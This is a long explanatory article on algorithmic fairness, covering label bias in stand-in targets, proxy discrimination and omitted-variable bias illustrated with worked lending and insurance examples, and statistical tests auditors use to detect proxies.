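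Builders who cannot change the target may still be able to reduce the damage by removing features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) use arrests to explain why in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has no effect on whether people commit crimes, that person has probably committed fewer, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model given the neighbourhood as a feature will correctly predict more future arrests for this person. But if its score is used to predict future crime, the person who has probably committed fewer crimes will be rated the higher risk.

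A proven rule for when to leave out a feature compares its correlation with the recorded target to its correlation with the true outcome, after accounting for the other features. If the two correlations have opposite signs, leaving the feature out improves predictions of the true outcome, at least when its effect in the model is linear. If the target differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more features generally help. Builders can calculate the correlation with the recorded target from their data, but to judge the correlation with the true outcome, they need some knowledge of how arrests or medical bills come about.

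The rule's practical lesson held up when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that the 2019 researchers had released. One model used all 150 available predictors. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It still predicted cost rather than health, but it had less information about who tends to have high costs.

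### The Amazon hiring tool

Amazon built an internal hiring model that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the model learned from past hiring decisions biased against women. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out that a missing feature could have had the same effect.

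Suppose managers rate applicants fairly, giving each a base rating of 10 plus 2 points for a useful skill that CVs do not mention. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women have the skill, men average 11.2 and women 10.8. If "women's" appears on every woman's CV and no man's, a model that predicts the ratings from CVs will learn to subtract 0.4 points for the word. Now suppose half of each group has the skill, so both deserve an average of 11, but managers add 0.2 points for men and subtract 0.2 for women. The averages are again 11.2 and 10.8, and the model learns the same penalty.

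In both versions, a woman with the skill gets a lower score than a man with it. But recording the skill would fix only the first, and distrusting the managers' ratings is right only in the second. We can't tell from the penalty alone which happened at Amazon.

Isley and colleagues tested a remedy on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. They treated these scores as the truth, then corrupted them by adding a random amount, averaging *b* points, to men's scores and subtracting a similar amount from women's. They raised *b* from 0 to 2.5, trained models on the corrupted scores, and assumed the programme would admit the top 20%.

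The first models used embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The researchers left out gender, but the embeddings carried it anyway: a simple model could identify an applicant's gender from them with an AUC of 0.996. To measure bias, the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the predictions. In theory, the gap between the versions should be

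$$\text{gap} = \text{gap with uncorrupted scores} + 2b \times d,$$

where *d* is how much the rewriting raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. It came to 0.91, so the models passed on about 91% of the injected bias. At *b* = 2.5, they admitted almost no women.

The first term in the formula was not zero, because even with the original scores, the models rated the male version of an application about 0.6 points lower, although the estimate is imprecise. Yet the officers' scores showed no significant difference between men and women with similar qualifications. The embeddings likely missed something relevant that was more common among women, so the models used gender as a proxy for it. This is the missing-feature explanation for Amazon with the sexes reversed, here in real data.

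To fix this, the researchers replaced the embeddings with a rubric. Working with admissions staff, they listed 396 things officers look for, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation, and had language models score every application on each. Models trained on the rubric showed almost no gap between the male and female versions at any level of injected bias. These models also admitted the most women and the applicants with the highest true scores. Removing gendered words from the applications worked less well, because the embeddings of the edited text still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.81.

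The embedding models were more accurate than the rubric models when measured against the corrupted scores. A team with only those scores to check against, as is normal, would have picked the worse model.

The experiment somewhat favours the rubric. The rubric's items came from the officers' own scoring guide, and the researchers revised it when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgement, so it was bound to recover the officers' scores well. A test that used first-year grades as the truth is more reassuring, because the rubric models again chose better students than the embedding models. But a rubric cannot remove bias in how much each item counts. The rubric included degree subjects, so when the researchers corrupted the scores to reward economics, business and engineering degrees, which more men than women hold, the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew.

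### How data scientists choose a target

The researchers in these experiments already suspected the target. To learn how data scientists choose targets in ordinary work, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen of them in late 2023, eight from education and seven from healthcare, for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). Almost all had started from the data they already had. They wanted a target that measured the right thing, but also one that a model could predict well, that was simple to explain, that would work at other sites, and that did not cost much.

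When these aims conflicted, participants often compromised on measuring the right thing. Several had fixed minimums for accuracy, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. Nobody described a comparable minimum for validity, probably because no single number sums it up. One participant modelling complications of diabetes found heart disease hard to predict and switched to kidney disease. Accuracy improved, but the features included kidney measurements closely related to the new target's definition, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter with a model for patients.

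Some participants were more careful. One wanted to measure children's reading ability but had proper test scores from only a few schools. The team predicted ability from how pupils did in an early online lesson and checked the predictions against the scores it had. Another had built an accurate model to flag possible coeliac disease, then realised that doctors had only tested patients who already looked ill, while the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The team could not find a way to fix this and dropped the project.

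A sample of fifteen people recruited through the researchers' professional networks cannot show how common these problems are. But the coeliac project is still a useful warning. Its accuracy figures looked fine, and it ended because one person thought about who was missing from the data.

### When nobody can know the right label

Sometimes the missing people cannot be added, even in principle. When a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors try to judge whether the patient could wake up. If the chances look hopeless, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody can then find out whether the patient would have recovered.

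*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) covers 2,676 such patients at one American hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, and the researchers trained models with ten ways of handling these patients' unknown outcomes. One method ignored these patients, another assumed that every withdrawal was correct, and a third copied the outcome of the most similar patient whose treatment had continued. Others used the opinions of a panel of 38 specialists, for example by averaging three experts' estimates or taking the most hopeful one.

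The ten models had nearly identical AUCs, between 0.921 and 0.927, on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions for the other patients differed widely. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the cut-off for continuing treatment. The model based on the most hopeful expert placed 0.6% of these other patients at or below that cut-off, while the model built on the assumption that every withdrawal was correct placed 52% there. For 323 patients, or 19.6%, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

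That last figure counts a disagreement between any two of ten models, and some of the ten are hard to defend. One was built on the assumption that doctors were always right, which makes little sense in a tool meant to improve on doctors. Without that model and the one that copied the most similar patient, no two models disagreed this sharply about more than 61 patients. For those 61, the choice of label might still decide whether treatment continues, and no accuracy test can show which model is right.

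Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that such a tool should instead predict something such as how experts have judged similar cases. This target would also be a substitute, but it would not be misleading as long as the screen displayed "experts usually expected recovery" rather than "this patient will recover".

### When a stand-in is good enough

Stand-in targets are more defensible than the hospital scandal suggests. Insurance files already record medical costs in the same units everywhere, and outsiders can check them. Few projects can assemble a panel of 38 specialists. Stand-ins are also available sooner. A school that waits for end-of-year test results to find struggling readers will find them a year late. Sometimes the convenient quantity is also the right one. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict costs, so the tool that misranked patients by illness could have served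 that purpose well.

For decisions about people, the defence holds if the stand-in misses the true quantity by about the same amount in every group. More precisely, if *H* is the quantity people care about and *R* is the model's score, then the average of *H* among people with the same *R* should not depend on their group:

$$E[H \mid R, \text{group A}] = E[H \mid R, \text{group B}].$$

To establish this, someone has to measure *H* itself, because calibration on the stand-in is not enough, as the hospital tool showed. A sample will often do, as with the reading tests, but it has to include people whom the old system overlooked, or it will repeat the mistake in the coeliac project. Where *H* is unknowable, as it is after life support ends, nobody can run the check, and the defence fails for any decision that depends on *H*. For care management, the check was feasible because the hospital already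 had the diagnoses and laboratory results that the researchers used.

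## Why does deleting race from the inputs not remove it from the predictions?

Even with the right target and accurate labels, a lender can delete race from its files and still get predictions that differ by race. This is usually because of redundant encoding, which means that other features, alone or in combination, still carry the information the lender deleted.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on fairness in algorithms, explains that "fairness through blindness", which means ignoring attributes such as race, can fail when other data encode the same information. For example, deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and whom they are interested in would almost certainly not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted this from the sexual preferences of men's male friends. Such an encoding can affect decisions even if nobody at the company knows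 it exists.

### A zip code with no effect of its own

In another made-up example, a lender has 1,000 borrowers in group A and 1,000 in group B. This time, 20% of group A default, compared with 10% of group B, for reasons the lender has not recorded. The borrowers live in two zip codes of equal size, N and S. Where they live doesn't affect whether they repay, so a member of group A has a 20% risk of default in either zip code. But group A makes up 80% of the borrowers in N and only 20% in S.

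| Zip code | Group A: people | Group A: defaults | Group B: people | Group B: defaults | Overall default rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N | 800 | 160 | 200 | 20 | 18% |
| S | 200 | 40 | 800 | 80 | 12% |

A model that minimises squared error using only the zip code will predict 18% for everyone in N and 12% for everyone in S. The average prediction is 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 12%, or 16.8%, for group A, and 13.2% for group B. So 3.6 points of the 10-point gap between the groups remain in the predictions, even though the lender deleted group from the inputs.

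Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, give the general formula behind this. If *x* stands for the features and *d* for the group, the blind prediction is

$$\mu(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\,\mu(x,d).$$

This prediction is the average of the predictions one would make for each group, weighted by how likely someone with those features is to belong to that group. For N that is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, which gives the same 18%. The computer can arrive at this figure just by matching the default rates in the records, without calculating anyone's probable race.

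The averages hide large errors for individuals. A member of group B who lives in N has a 10% risk but gets a score of 18%, because most people in N belong to group A. A member of group A who lives in S has a 20% risk but gets a score of 12%.

The blind model lowers group A's average score from 20% to 16.8%, so the group as a whole does better than under a model that uses group membership. The blind model that Coots and colleagues trained on real loans also underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. The lending platform's profits fit that pattern, since loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. That suggests Black borrowers got relatively cheap credit for their risk. Women got relatively expensive credit, with returns of 9.1% against 8.3% for men. Blindness can therefore either help or hurt a disadvantaged group.

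### How much of the gap comes back

Statisticians know this problem as omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out something that affects the outcome, the features that correlate with it pick up part of its effect. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the formula for a model with one feature. Suppose the outcome is really

$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + \beta s + e,$$

where *x* is the feature, *s* is the protected characteristic and *e* is random noise. If the builders leave out *s* and fit the rest by least squares (that is, by minimising squared error), the coefficient on *x* comes out as

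$$b_1 + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

In the example, let *x* be 1 for N and 0 for S, and let *s* be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The zip code has no effect of its own, so *b*₁ is 0, while β is 10 points. The covariance of *x* and *s* is 0.15 and the variance of *x* is 0.25, so the coefficient is 10 × 0.6, or 6 points, which is the difference between 18% and 12%. Collecting more records would not shrink this bias. It disappears only if the groups have the same risk once *x* is known (β = 0) or if *x* is uncorrelated with the group.

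With any number of features there is a simple rule for how much of the gap returns, as long as none of them has an effect of its own. The outcome is then *y* = *a* + β*s* + *e*, with *e* unrelated to the features. Least squares predicts a sum by adding up its predictions of the parts, and the features say nothing about *e*, so the blind prediction is

$$\hat{y} = a + \beta\,\hat{s},$$

where *ŝ* is the least-squares prediction of group membership from the same features. The gap between the groups' average predictions is therefore β times the gap between their average values of *ŝ*.

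Because *s* is either 0 or 1, the gap between the two groups' averages of any quantity equals its covariance with *s*, divided by the variance of *s*. Least-squares errors are also uncorrelated with the predictions, which makes the covariance of *ŝ* and *s* equal to the variance of *ŝ*. Putting these together,

$$\text{gap in predictions} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \beta R^2.$$

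*R*² is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. It is 0 if the features carry no information about the group and 1 if they identify it perfectly. In the example, *ŝ* is 0.8 in N and 0.2 in S, so its variance is 0.09. The variance of *s* is 0.25, so *R*² is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and 36% of the 10 points is 3.6.

The rule also implies that less of the gap returns when one group is small. Suppose group A made up only 10% of borrowers, while 80% of group A still lived in N and 80% of group B still lived in S. Then only about 31% of the people in N would belong to group A, *R*² would fall to about 0.17, and 1.7 of the 10 points would return.

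### Many weak features

Deleting the zip code as well rarely removes the information about race from a file with many features, because the remaining features can reveal it together. Suppose the lender instead has a list of yes-or-no facts about each borrower, such as whether they shop at a particular store. Each fact is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so one fact alone reveals little about a borrower's group. Suppose also that within each group the facts are independent of one another and of default. If the groups are the same size and there are *k* facts, *R*² is *k*/(*k* + 24).

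| Number of weak features | *R*² with group membership | Points of the 10-point gap that return |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

Fourteen weak features bring back slightly more of the gap than the zip code did, and a hundred bring back most of it. Real features overlap, since someone's store, school and bus route may all reflect the same neighbourhood, so each new one usually adds less than this. But Xiang (2021) points out in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that algorithms can use far more variables than a person can, which gives them many more potential proxy features.

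Ordinary shopping data can predict race fairly well. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) predicted US consumers' characteristics from their purchases, with an AUC of 0.81 for whether someone was Black, 0.79 for whether they were White, and about 0.9 for gender. The study treats these figures as lower bounds because its dataset was limited and its models simple. The zip code in the example has a similar AUC, 0.80, but 36% of the gap returned when the groups were equal in size and 17% when group A was a tenth of the population, so the AUC is not the share of a gap that will return.

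Mortgage files also contain clues to race. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) added income, loan amount, the lender's decision and any reason for denial to estimates of race based on surname and address. The better estimates help auditors measure gaps in approval rates when nobody has recorded race. But a lender's own model can also pick up clues to race from income and loan amount.

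When features overlap, deleting any one of them may not remove their shared effect on the predictions. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) considers two features that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, may split the effect evenly between them. Lasso, which uses a different penalty, may give either one a coefficient of zero. An auditor who removes whichever feature has the large coefficient may move the effect to the other one.

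### When the zip code also matters in its own right

So far the zip code has had no effect of its own, so it has been easy to argue against using it. Now suppose that living in N raises anyone's risk of default by 2 percentage points, perhaps because local employers are less stable. Members of group A then default at 22% in N and 20% in S, and members of group B default at 12% in N and 10% in S.

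A model given only the zip code now predicts 20% in N and 12% in S. Its coefficient is 8 points, of which 2 are the effect of the place and 6 come from who lives there. The groups' average predictions differ by 4.8 points, which is the same 3.6 as before plus 1.2 because more of group A lives where the risk is higher.

The lender sees only the 8-point difference in default rates. If the zip code itself added 8 points and the group made no difference, the two default rates would again be 20% and 12%, and the lender would train the same model. Without group membership in its records, the lender can't tell these two situations apart, however many records it has. For this reason, Žliobaitė argues that builders need data on the protected characteristic during training, even if the finished model never uses it.

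Dropping the zip code would remove all 8 points and give everyone a prediction of 16%. This removes the proxy but also discards a real difference in risk, so borrowers in S would cover part of the cost of lending in N. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes a similar dilemma for analysts who test decisions for discrimination. If zip code carries legitimate information, leaving it out of the test also creates omitted-variable bias.

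In an example from Žliobaitė, salaries in an invented society start at 1,000 and rise by 100 for each year of education, but immigrants get 500 less. A least-squares model fitted to ten people's records without ethnicity estimates a base salary of 602 and an increase of 128 per year of education. The extra 28 is omitted-variable bias, because the immigrants in the data have less education and the education estimate therefore includes part of their 500 penalty. Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the characteristic is "likely to amplify discrimination".

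The blind model produces an average gap of about 333, which is worse for immigrants than the gap of 260 that would result from paying everyone for education alone. But the gap in the original salaries is 760, so the model doesn't amplify the disparity in the society that produced the data. About 73 points of the 500-point penalty remain, or 15%, which is also the *R*² between education and ethnicity.

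### Proxies that nobody chose

Banks that refused to serve Black neighbourhoods in the mid-twentieth century, a practice known as redlining, often deliberately used geography to avoid Black customers. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model built for accuracy can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

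They define proxy discrimination more narrowly than disparate impact, because the practice must also be useful at least partly *because* it burdens the protected group. In their example, a life insurer uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model controlled for the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of those who pay more may be Black, because it would predict claims just as well after controlling for race.

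Training gives weight to any correlation that lowers the loss, whatever the reason for the correlation. If a protected characteristic helps to predict the target and the builders delete it, features that correlate with it become more useful than their own effects would justify, and training gives them larger coefficients. Prince and Schwarcz write of AIs "seeking out" proxies, but training can produce this effect without searching for race. In the zip code example, the effect consists entirely of the 6 points on the zip code.

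They call the result "virtually inevitable", but only for characteristics that are "directly predictive", meaning that the available neutral data cannot capture their predictive power more directly. This can happen in two ways:

- The characteristic causes the outcome. The gene variant for Huntington's disease almost always leads to the disease, so an insurer's model without test results could rely on family history or visits to a support group's website. More data would only make the proxies better.
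- The characteristic stands in for something hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and few insurers have good data on care. Devices that record sudden braking could eventually make sex less useful.

The problem is avoidable if the missing quantity is easy to record. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job that requires height and a model that has no data on applicants' heights, so it uses viewing habits as a proxy for sex, and sex as a proxy for height. Adding applicants' heights to the inputs would end this use of proxies.

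The same fix ends the proxying in the lender's model, but the gap between the groups returns in full. Suppose the difference in default rates came from savings, which the lender had not recorded. People with no savings default 25% of the time and people with some default 5% of the time, whatever their group or zip code, and 75% of group A has no savings, compared with 25% of group B. Once the lender records savings, the zip code adds nothing and its coefficient drops to zero. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) treats this as a case without indirect discrimination, because the protected characteristic has no influence on the outcome once the features are known. Yet the average predictions are now 20% for group A and 10% for group B. Recording savings therefore does little to satisfy anyone who objects to the 10-point gap itself, perhaps because past discrimination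 explains the lack of savings.

An inevitable effect can be large or small, depending on how much the characteristic adds to the prediction and how well the features reveal it. A small effect can get lost in the noise of a small dataset. In the lending audit, even tens of thousands of loans were not enough for the blind model to recover the whole difference in risk.

Prince and Schwarcz are also pessimistic about banning the obvious proxies. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars health insurers and employers from using family history as well as genetic test results, and they expect models to use slightly less accurate substitutes instead. But those losses of accuracy add up. In the table of weak features, cutting the number of features from 100 to 14 reduces the returned gap from 8.1 points to 3.7. The Affordable Care Act sets a much stricter limit, letting American health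 insurers vary premiums only by family size, area, age and smoking. Prince and Schwarcz accept that a short list of permitted features can prevent proxying, but they say it would make AI almost useless for the task.

### What blindness still achieves

A model that doesn't use race as an input gives the same score to any two applicants whose other features are identical. This rules out the most direct misuse, in which a lender marks someone down solely for their race. The Stanford course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes looking at the feature list as the easiest check to do "and the hardest to defend".

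That simplicity appeals to regulators. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to protect models from disparate-impact claims if they were predictive and did not rely on substitutes or close proxies for protected characteristics. Xiang objects that many weak proxies would pass such a test. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020, saying it was too early to address algorithms more directly.

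Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that builders often don't need to include a protected characteristic to make a model accurate, because several models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still treat groups differently. In Austria, an algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed people used gender as an input, and officials defended it by saying that its predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver find that a model without gender would have worked equally well and been fairer, by which they mean a smaller gap in how often each group gets a positive classification.

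The first version of the zip-code example shows why this can happen. With a threshold of 15%, a lender that uses group membership refuses everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so a 10-point difference in risk becomes a 100-point difference in refusal rates. A lender that uses only the zip code refuses everyone in N, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Compared with the first lender, it avoids 180 defaults instead of 200 and turns away 820 good customers instead of 800. Many people would accept that loss to narrow the gap from 100 points to 60, though the 200 members of group B who live in N might object because only the second lender refuses them.

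Excluding race does the most damage when companies leave it out of their records as well as their models. Xiang reports that people who work on algorithmic fairness rarely have the demographic data to check for bias, except where the law requires companies to collect it, and that fear of liability discourages them from trying. The advantages of excluding race are that identical files get equal scores and anyone can inspect the feature list. Both depend only on keeping race out of the model, so a lender can keep them and still give its auditors a file that includes race.

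## How can one tell whether a feature is acting as a proxy?

Even auditors with data on race need to know what to look for, because calling zip code a proxy for race can mean different things. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* contrasts two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes how strongly zip code and race are correlated, which anyone can check in census tables. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes how a model works, so checking it requires studying the model or its predictions.

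### What counts as a proxy

On the loosest definition, zip code is a proxy for race wherever the two correlate. That correlation depends on the population, since a zip code may reveal a lot about race in a segregated city and very little across a whole state. The definition also covers features that few people would object to. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* gives the example of a gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia. The variant is more common in some racial groups, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is not using it as a substitute for race.

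Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids this problem because it depends on why the feature is useful. In the example of zip codes N and S, the place itself has no effect on default. Zip code helps the lender only because of who lives there, so it is a proxy. Real zip codes are harder to classify. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, imagines a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but uses zip code to predict repayment, and so disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman argues that zip code would not be a proxy here under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because it is also correlated with wealth and income and would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race.

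That verdict depends on Hellman's strict reading, in which a feature is a proxy only if all of its usefulness comes from its correlation with race. Prince and Schwarcz wrote that the usefulness must come "at least in part" from that correlation. If living in N adds 2 points to the risk of default and the racial mix adds another 6, zip code is a proxy by their wording but not on Hellman's reading. Their wording seems more workable, because few real zip codes predict default for a single reason.

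In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) instead look inside the model for proxy use, which they define as an intermediate step in the calculation that is strongly associated with the protected characteristic and affects the result. Suppose a bank serves four zip codes, two where everyone is Black and two where everyone is White. If its model refuses all applicants from the two Black zip codes, it contains a step that amounts to checking the applicant's race. If it refuses all applicants from one Black and one White zip code, it still uses zip code, but the step isn't associated with race. So zip code can be a proxy in one model and not in another.

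A bank can hide discrimination by zip code from anyone who only compares approval rates. Suppose that in Black zip codes it refuses applicants who are keen to borrow and approves those who are not, and does the opposite in White zip codes. If half of each group is keen, the bank approves 50% of both groups, yet it refuses every Black applicant who really wants a loan. An auditor who can read the model would find the step that sorts applicants by zip code.

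To allow for imperfect proxies, Datta and colleagues measure the association between a step's result *X* and the characteristic *Z* as

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X\mid Z) + H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if *X* and *Z* each determine the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The influence of a step is the probability that the decision would change if one applicant's result at that step were swapped for that of another applicant drawn at random. The auditor sets a minimum for both numbers. For a lender that refuses everyone in N and approves everyone in S, the influence is 0.5 but the association is only about 0.16, so the verdict on zip code depends on where the auditor puts the minimum for association.

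The association has to run in both directions, which can produce odd results. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a locker number scores low even though it identifies the user's sex, because knowing someone's sex is not enough to work out their locker number. Datta and colleagues require both directions because, with enough features, the inputs taken together will almost always predict race, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model. They leave people to judge whether a proxy use is acceptable, since a business may have a legitimate need for it.

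Other definitions depend on how the correlation arose. Hellman discusses a historical account, on which zip code is a proxy for race because past discrimination explains who lives where. This account fits the bank example well, but it does not fit Prince and Schwarcz's example of a Facebook group for people at genetic risk of cancer. Membership seems an obvious proxy for genetic information, yet people would join such a group even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* also covers a purely causal version, on which a feature can be a proxy if the protected characteristic is one of its causes. Zip code would qualify if race affects where people can live, whether or not anyone meant harm.

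In US constitutional law, discrimination depends on intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although almost all veterans were men, because the legislature had not passed it to exclude women. By that standard, a zip code selected during training would almost never count as a proxy for race, because no person chose it for that connection.

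Hellman does not think we can settle which definition is right by looking at usage, because people use the word "proxy" in all these ways. Hellman finds it more useful to ask whether to treat a decision based on zip code as if it were based on race, which depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects race. Hellman argues that decisions based on race tend to demean people. Refusing loans by zip code carries a similar message because the history of redlining is so well known, which makes zip code a plausible proxy for race, though a less clear one than a degree from a women's college is for sex. A difficulty with this view is that obscure features carry no message. A hundred shopping habits together can reproduce more of a racial gap than a zip code can, but hardly anyone would find their use demeaning.

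*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, shows that courts have not been consistent either. In *Williams v. Dart*, Black defendants sued the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, who had kept them in jail after judges granted them bail. He had considered their neighbourhoods, past arrests and current charges. A federal appeals court accepted neighbourhood as a plausible proxy for race because Chicago is so segregated, and arrest history for similar reasons. It left the charges aside, although racial disparities in charging are also well documented. Another appeals court, in a case about an employer that banned locs, held that the law protects only traits people cannot change. Under that rule, zip code could not be a proxy, because people can move.

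The article concludes that no technical property makes a feature a racial proxy, and that the choice of what counts as one is moral and political. That seems right about the definition, but once a lender or regulator has chosen one, whether a zip code meets it is partly an empirical question, and the tests in use measure different things.

### Predicting race from the features

The most direct test is to train a second model that predicts the protected characteristic from all the features of the first. The auditor can score this second model with the AUC or with *R*², the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that a high score shows only that proxy discrimination is possible, not how much of it occurs in a particular pricing model.

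The test's *R*² can even rise when proxying ends. Suppose the lender in the zip-code example starts to record savings, which fully explain the difference in default rates. Zip code then drops out of the model, and the proxying ends. But savings also differ between the groups, so if savings and zip code are unrelated within each group, *R*² rises from 0.36 to 0.47. An auditor who looked only at this test would think the problem had got worse.

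### Watching a coefficient move

Another test checks whether a feature's coefficient changes when the auditor adds the protected characteristic. The auditor fits two regressions to the model's prices or scores:

$$P = \mu + \phi W + \gamma X + \varepsilon$$

$$P = \mu' + \phi' W + \kappa A + \gamma' X + \varepsilon'$$

Here *P* is the price, *W* is the suspect feature, *X* stands for accepted risk factors and *A* is the protected characteristic. If *W* was doing some of the work of *A*, its coefficient shrinks when *A* enters. This is the omitted-variable formula again, because

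$$\phi - \phi' = \kappa\,\delta,$$

where δ is the coefficient on *W* when one predicts *A* from *W* and *X*. The test fits Prince and Schwarcz's definition closely. Applied to default rates in the two-zip-code example, it moves the coefficient on zip code from 6 points to 0, or from 8 points to 2 if the place has an effect of its own. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same comparison in 2007 to study credit scores in car insurance, and Colorado has proposed it for insurers.

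Huang and Hooker applied it to 34 car insurers in Illinois. ProPublica and Consumer Reports had collected the insurers' 2017 quotes in 923 zip codes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The protected characteristic was whether at least half of a zip code's residents were not White, which was true of 104 zip codes. Huang and Hooker tested the logarithm of "state risk", the average insurance loss per vehicle in each zip code according to state figures, rather than zip code itself. Their regressions also included an indicator for Chicago.

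Their main finding is about statistics. The usual check on whether a shift could be due to chance adds the variances of the two coefficients, as if they came from separate data. But both regressions use the same prices, so most of the error in one coefficient also appears in the other and cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi-\phi') = \mathrm{Var}(\phi) + \mathrm{Var}(\phi') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\phi').$$

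Including the last term cut the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. The shift was statistically significant for all 34 insurers with the term included and for none without it. For Farmers Automobile, the test statistic rose from 1.07 to 12.59, where the cut-off was 1.645.

With thousands of quotes, even a trivial shift can be significant, so Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer only if the coefficient also moved by more than 10%, a minimum they chose themselves. Sixteen insurers passed that mark, with shifts of between 10.2% and 22.2%. (Two passages in the paper give 17, but its list has 16 names.)

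A separate comparison found that every insurer charged more in the mostly non-White zip codes after the same controls, by between 9% and 43%, or $34 to $158 a year. Putting the two results side by side reveals a weakness in the flags:

| Insurer | Extra charge in mostly non-White zip codes | Shift in the coefficient | Flagged? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Farmers Automobile | 34% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | 32% | 9.3% | No |
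| USAA Casualty | 10% | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | 9% | 7.8% | No |

Metropolitan Group's extra charge is about three times USAA Casualty's, but only USAA Casualty gets a flag. The difference comes from the formula for the relative shift, κδ/φ, where κ is the extra charge and φ measures how steeply an insurer's prices rise with state risk. The value of δ depends on the zip codes, not on anyone's prices, and the published figures imply that it is about 0.09 for each of these insurers, so their relative shifts differ because κ/φ differs. Metropolitan Group's prices rise about twice as steeply as Farmers Automobile's, so a similar extra charge produces a much smaller relative shift. A regulator who cares about what drivers pay would do better to look at the extra charge itself.

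The data also cannot show that any insurer used state risk at all, let alone as a proxy. State risk is a state average from 2012 to 2014, and each insurer has its own loss records. The insurance industry made this objection to ProPublica's original analysis. Huang and Hooker accept that factors they could not observe may explain part of the extra charge, and they present the Illinois results as an illustration of their method.

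The coefficient test can also miss a proxy. Suppose the lender with zip codes N and S copies the rule from Datta and colleagues' example, refusing keen applicants in N and reluctant ones in S. If half of the people in each group and each zip code are keen, the refusal rate is 50% everywhere, and the coefficient on zip code is zero whether or not the regression includes group membership. The test finds no shift, although the lender refuses 80% of the keen applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B.

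### Looking for revealing values

A feature can be a strong clue to the race of a few people and almost no clue to the race of most. Country of birth is an example. Most of a lender's applicants were born in the United States, which is little indication of their race, but an applicant born in Haiti is very likely to be Black. A flexible model can use country of birth to treat those few applicants differently, even though a measure that averages over all applicants may barely detect its link to race.

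Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks for a feature's most revealing value. The test flags a feature *X* as a proxy for membership of a group (*Z* = 1) if

$$\max_X P(Z=1\mid X) \ge T.$$

For a feature such as country of birth, the auditor calculates the group's share among people with each value and takes the highest share. For a numerical feature such as income, the auditor first divides people into bands, such as ten of equal size.

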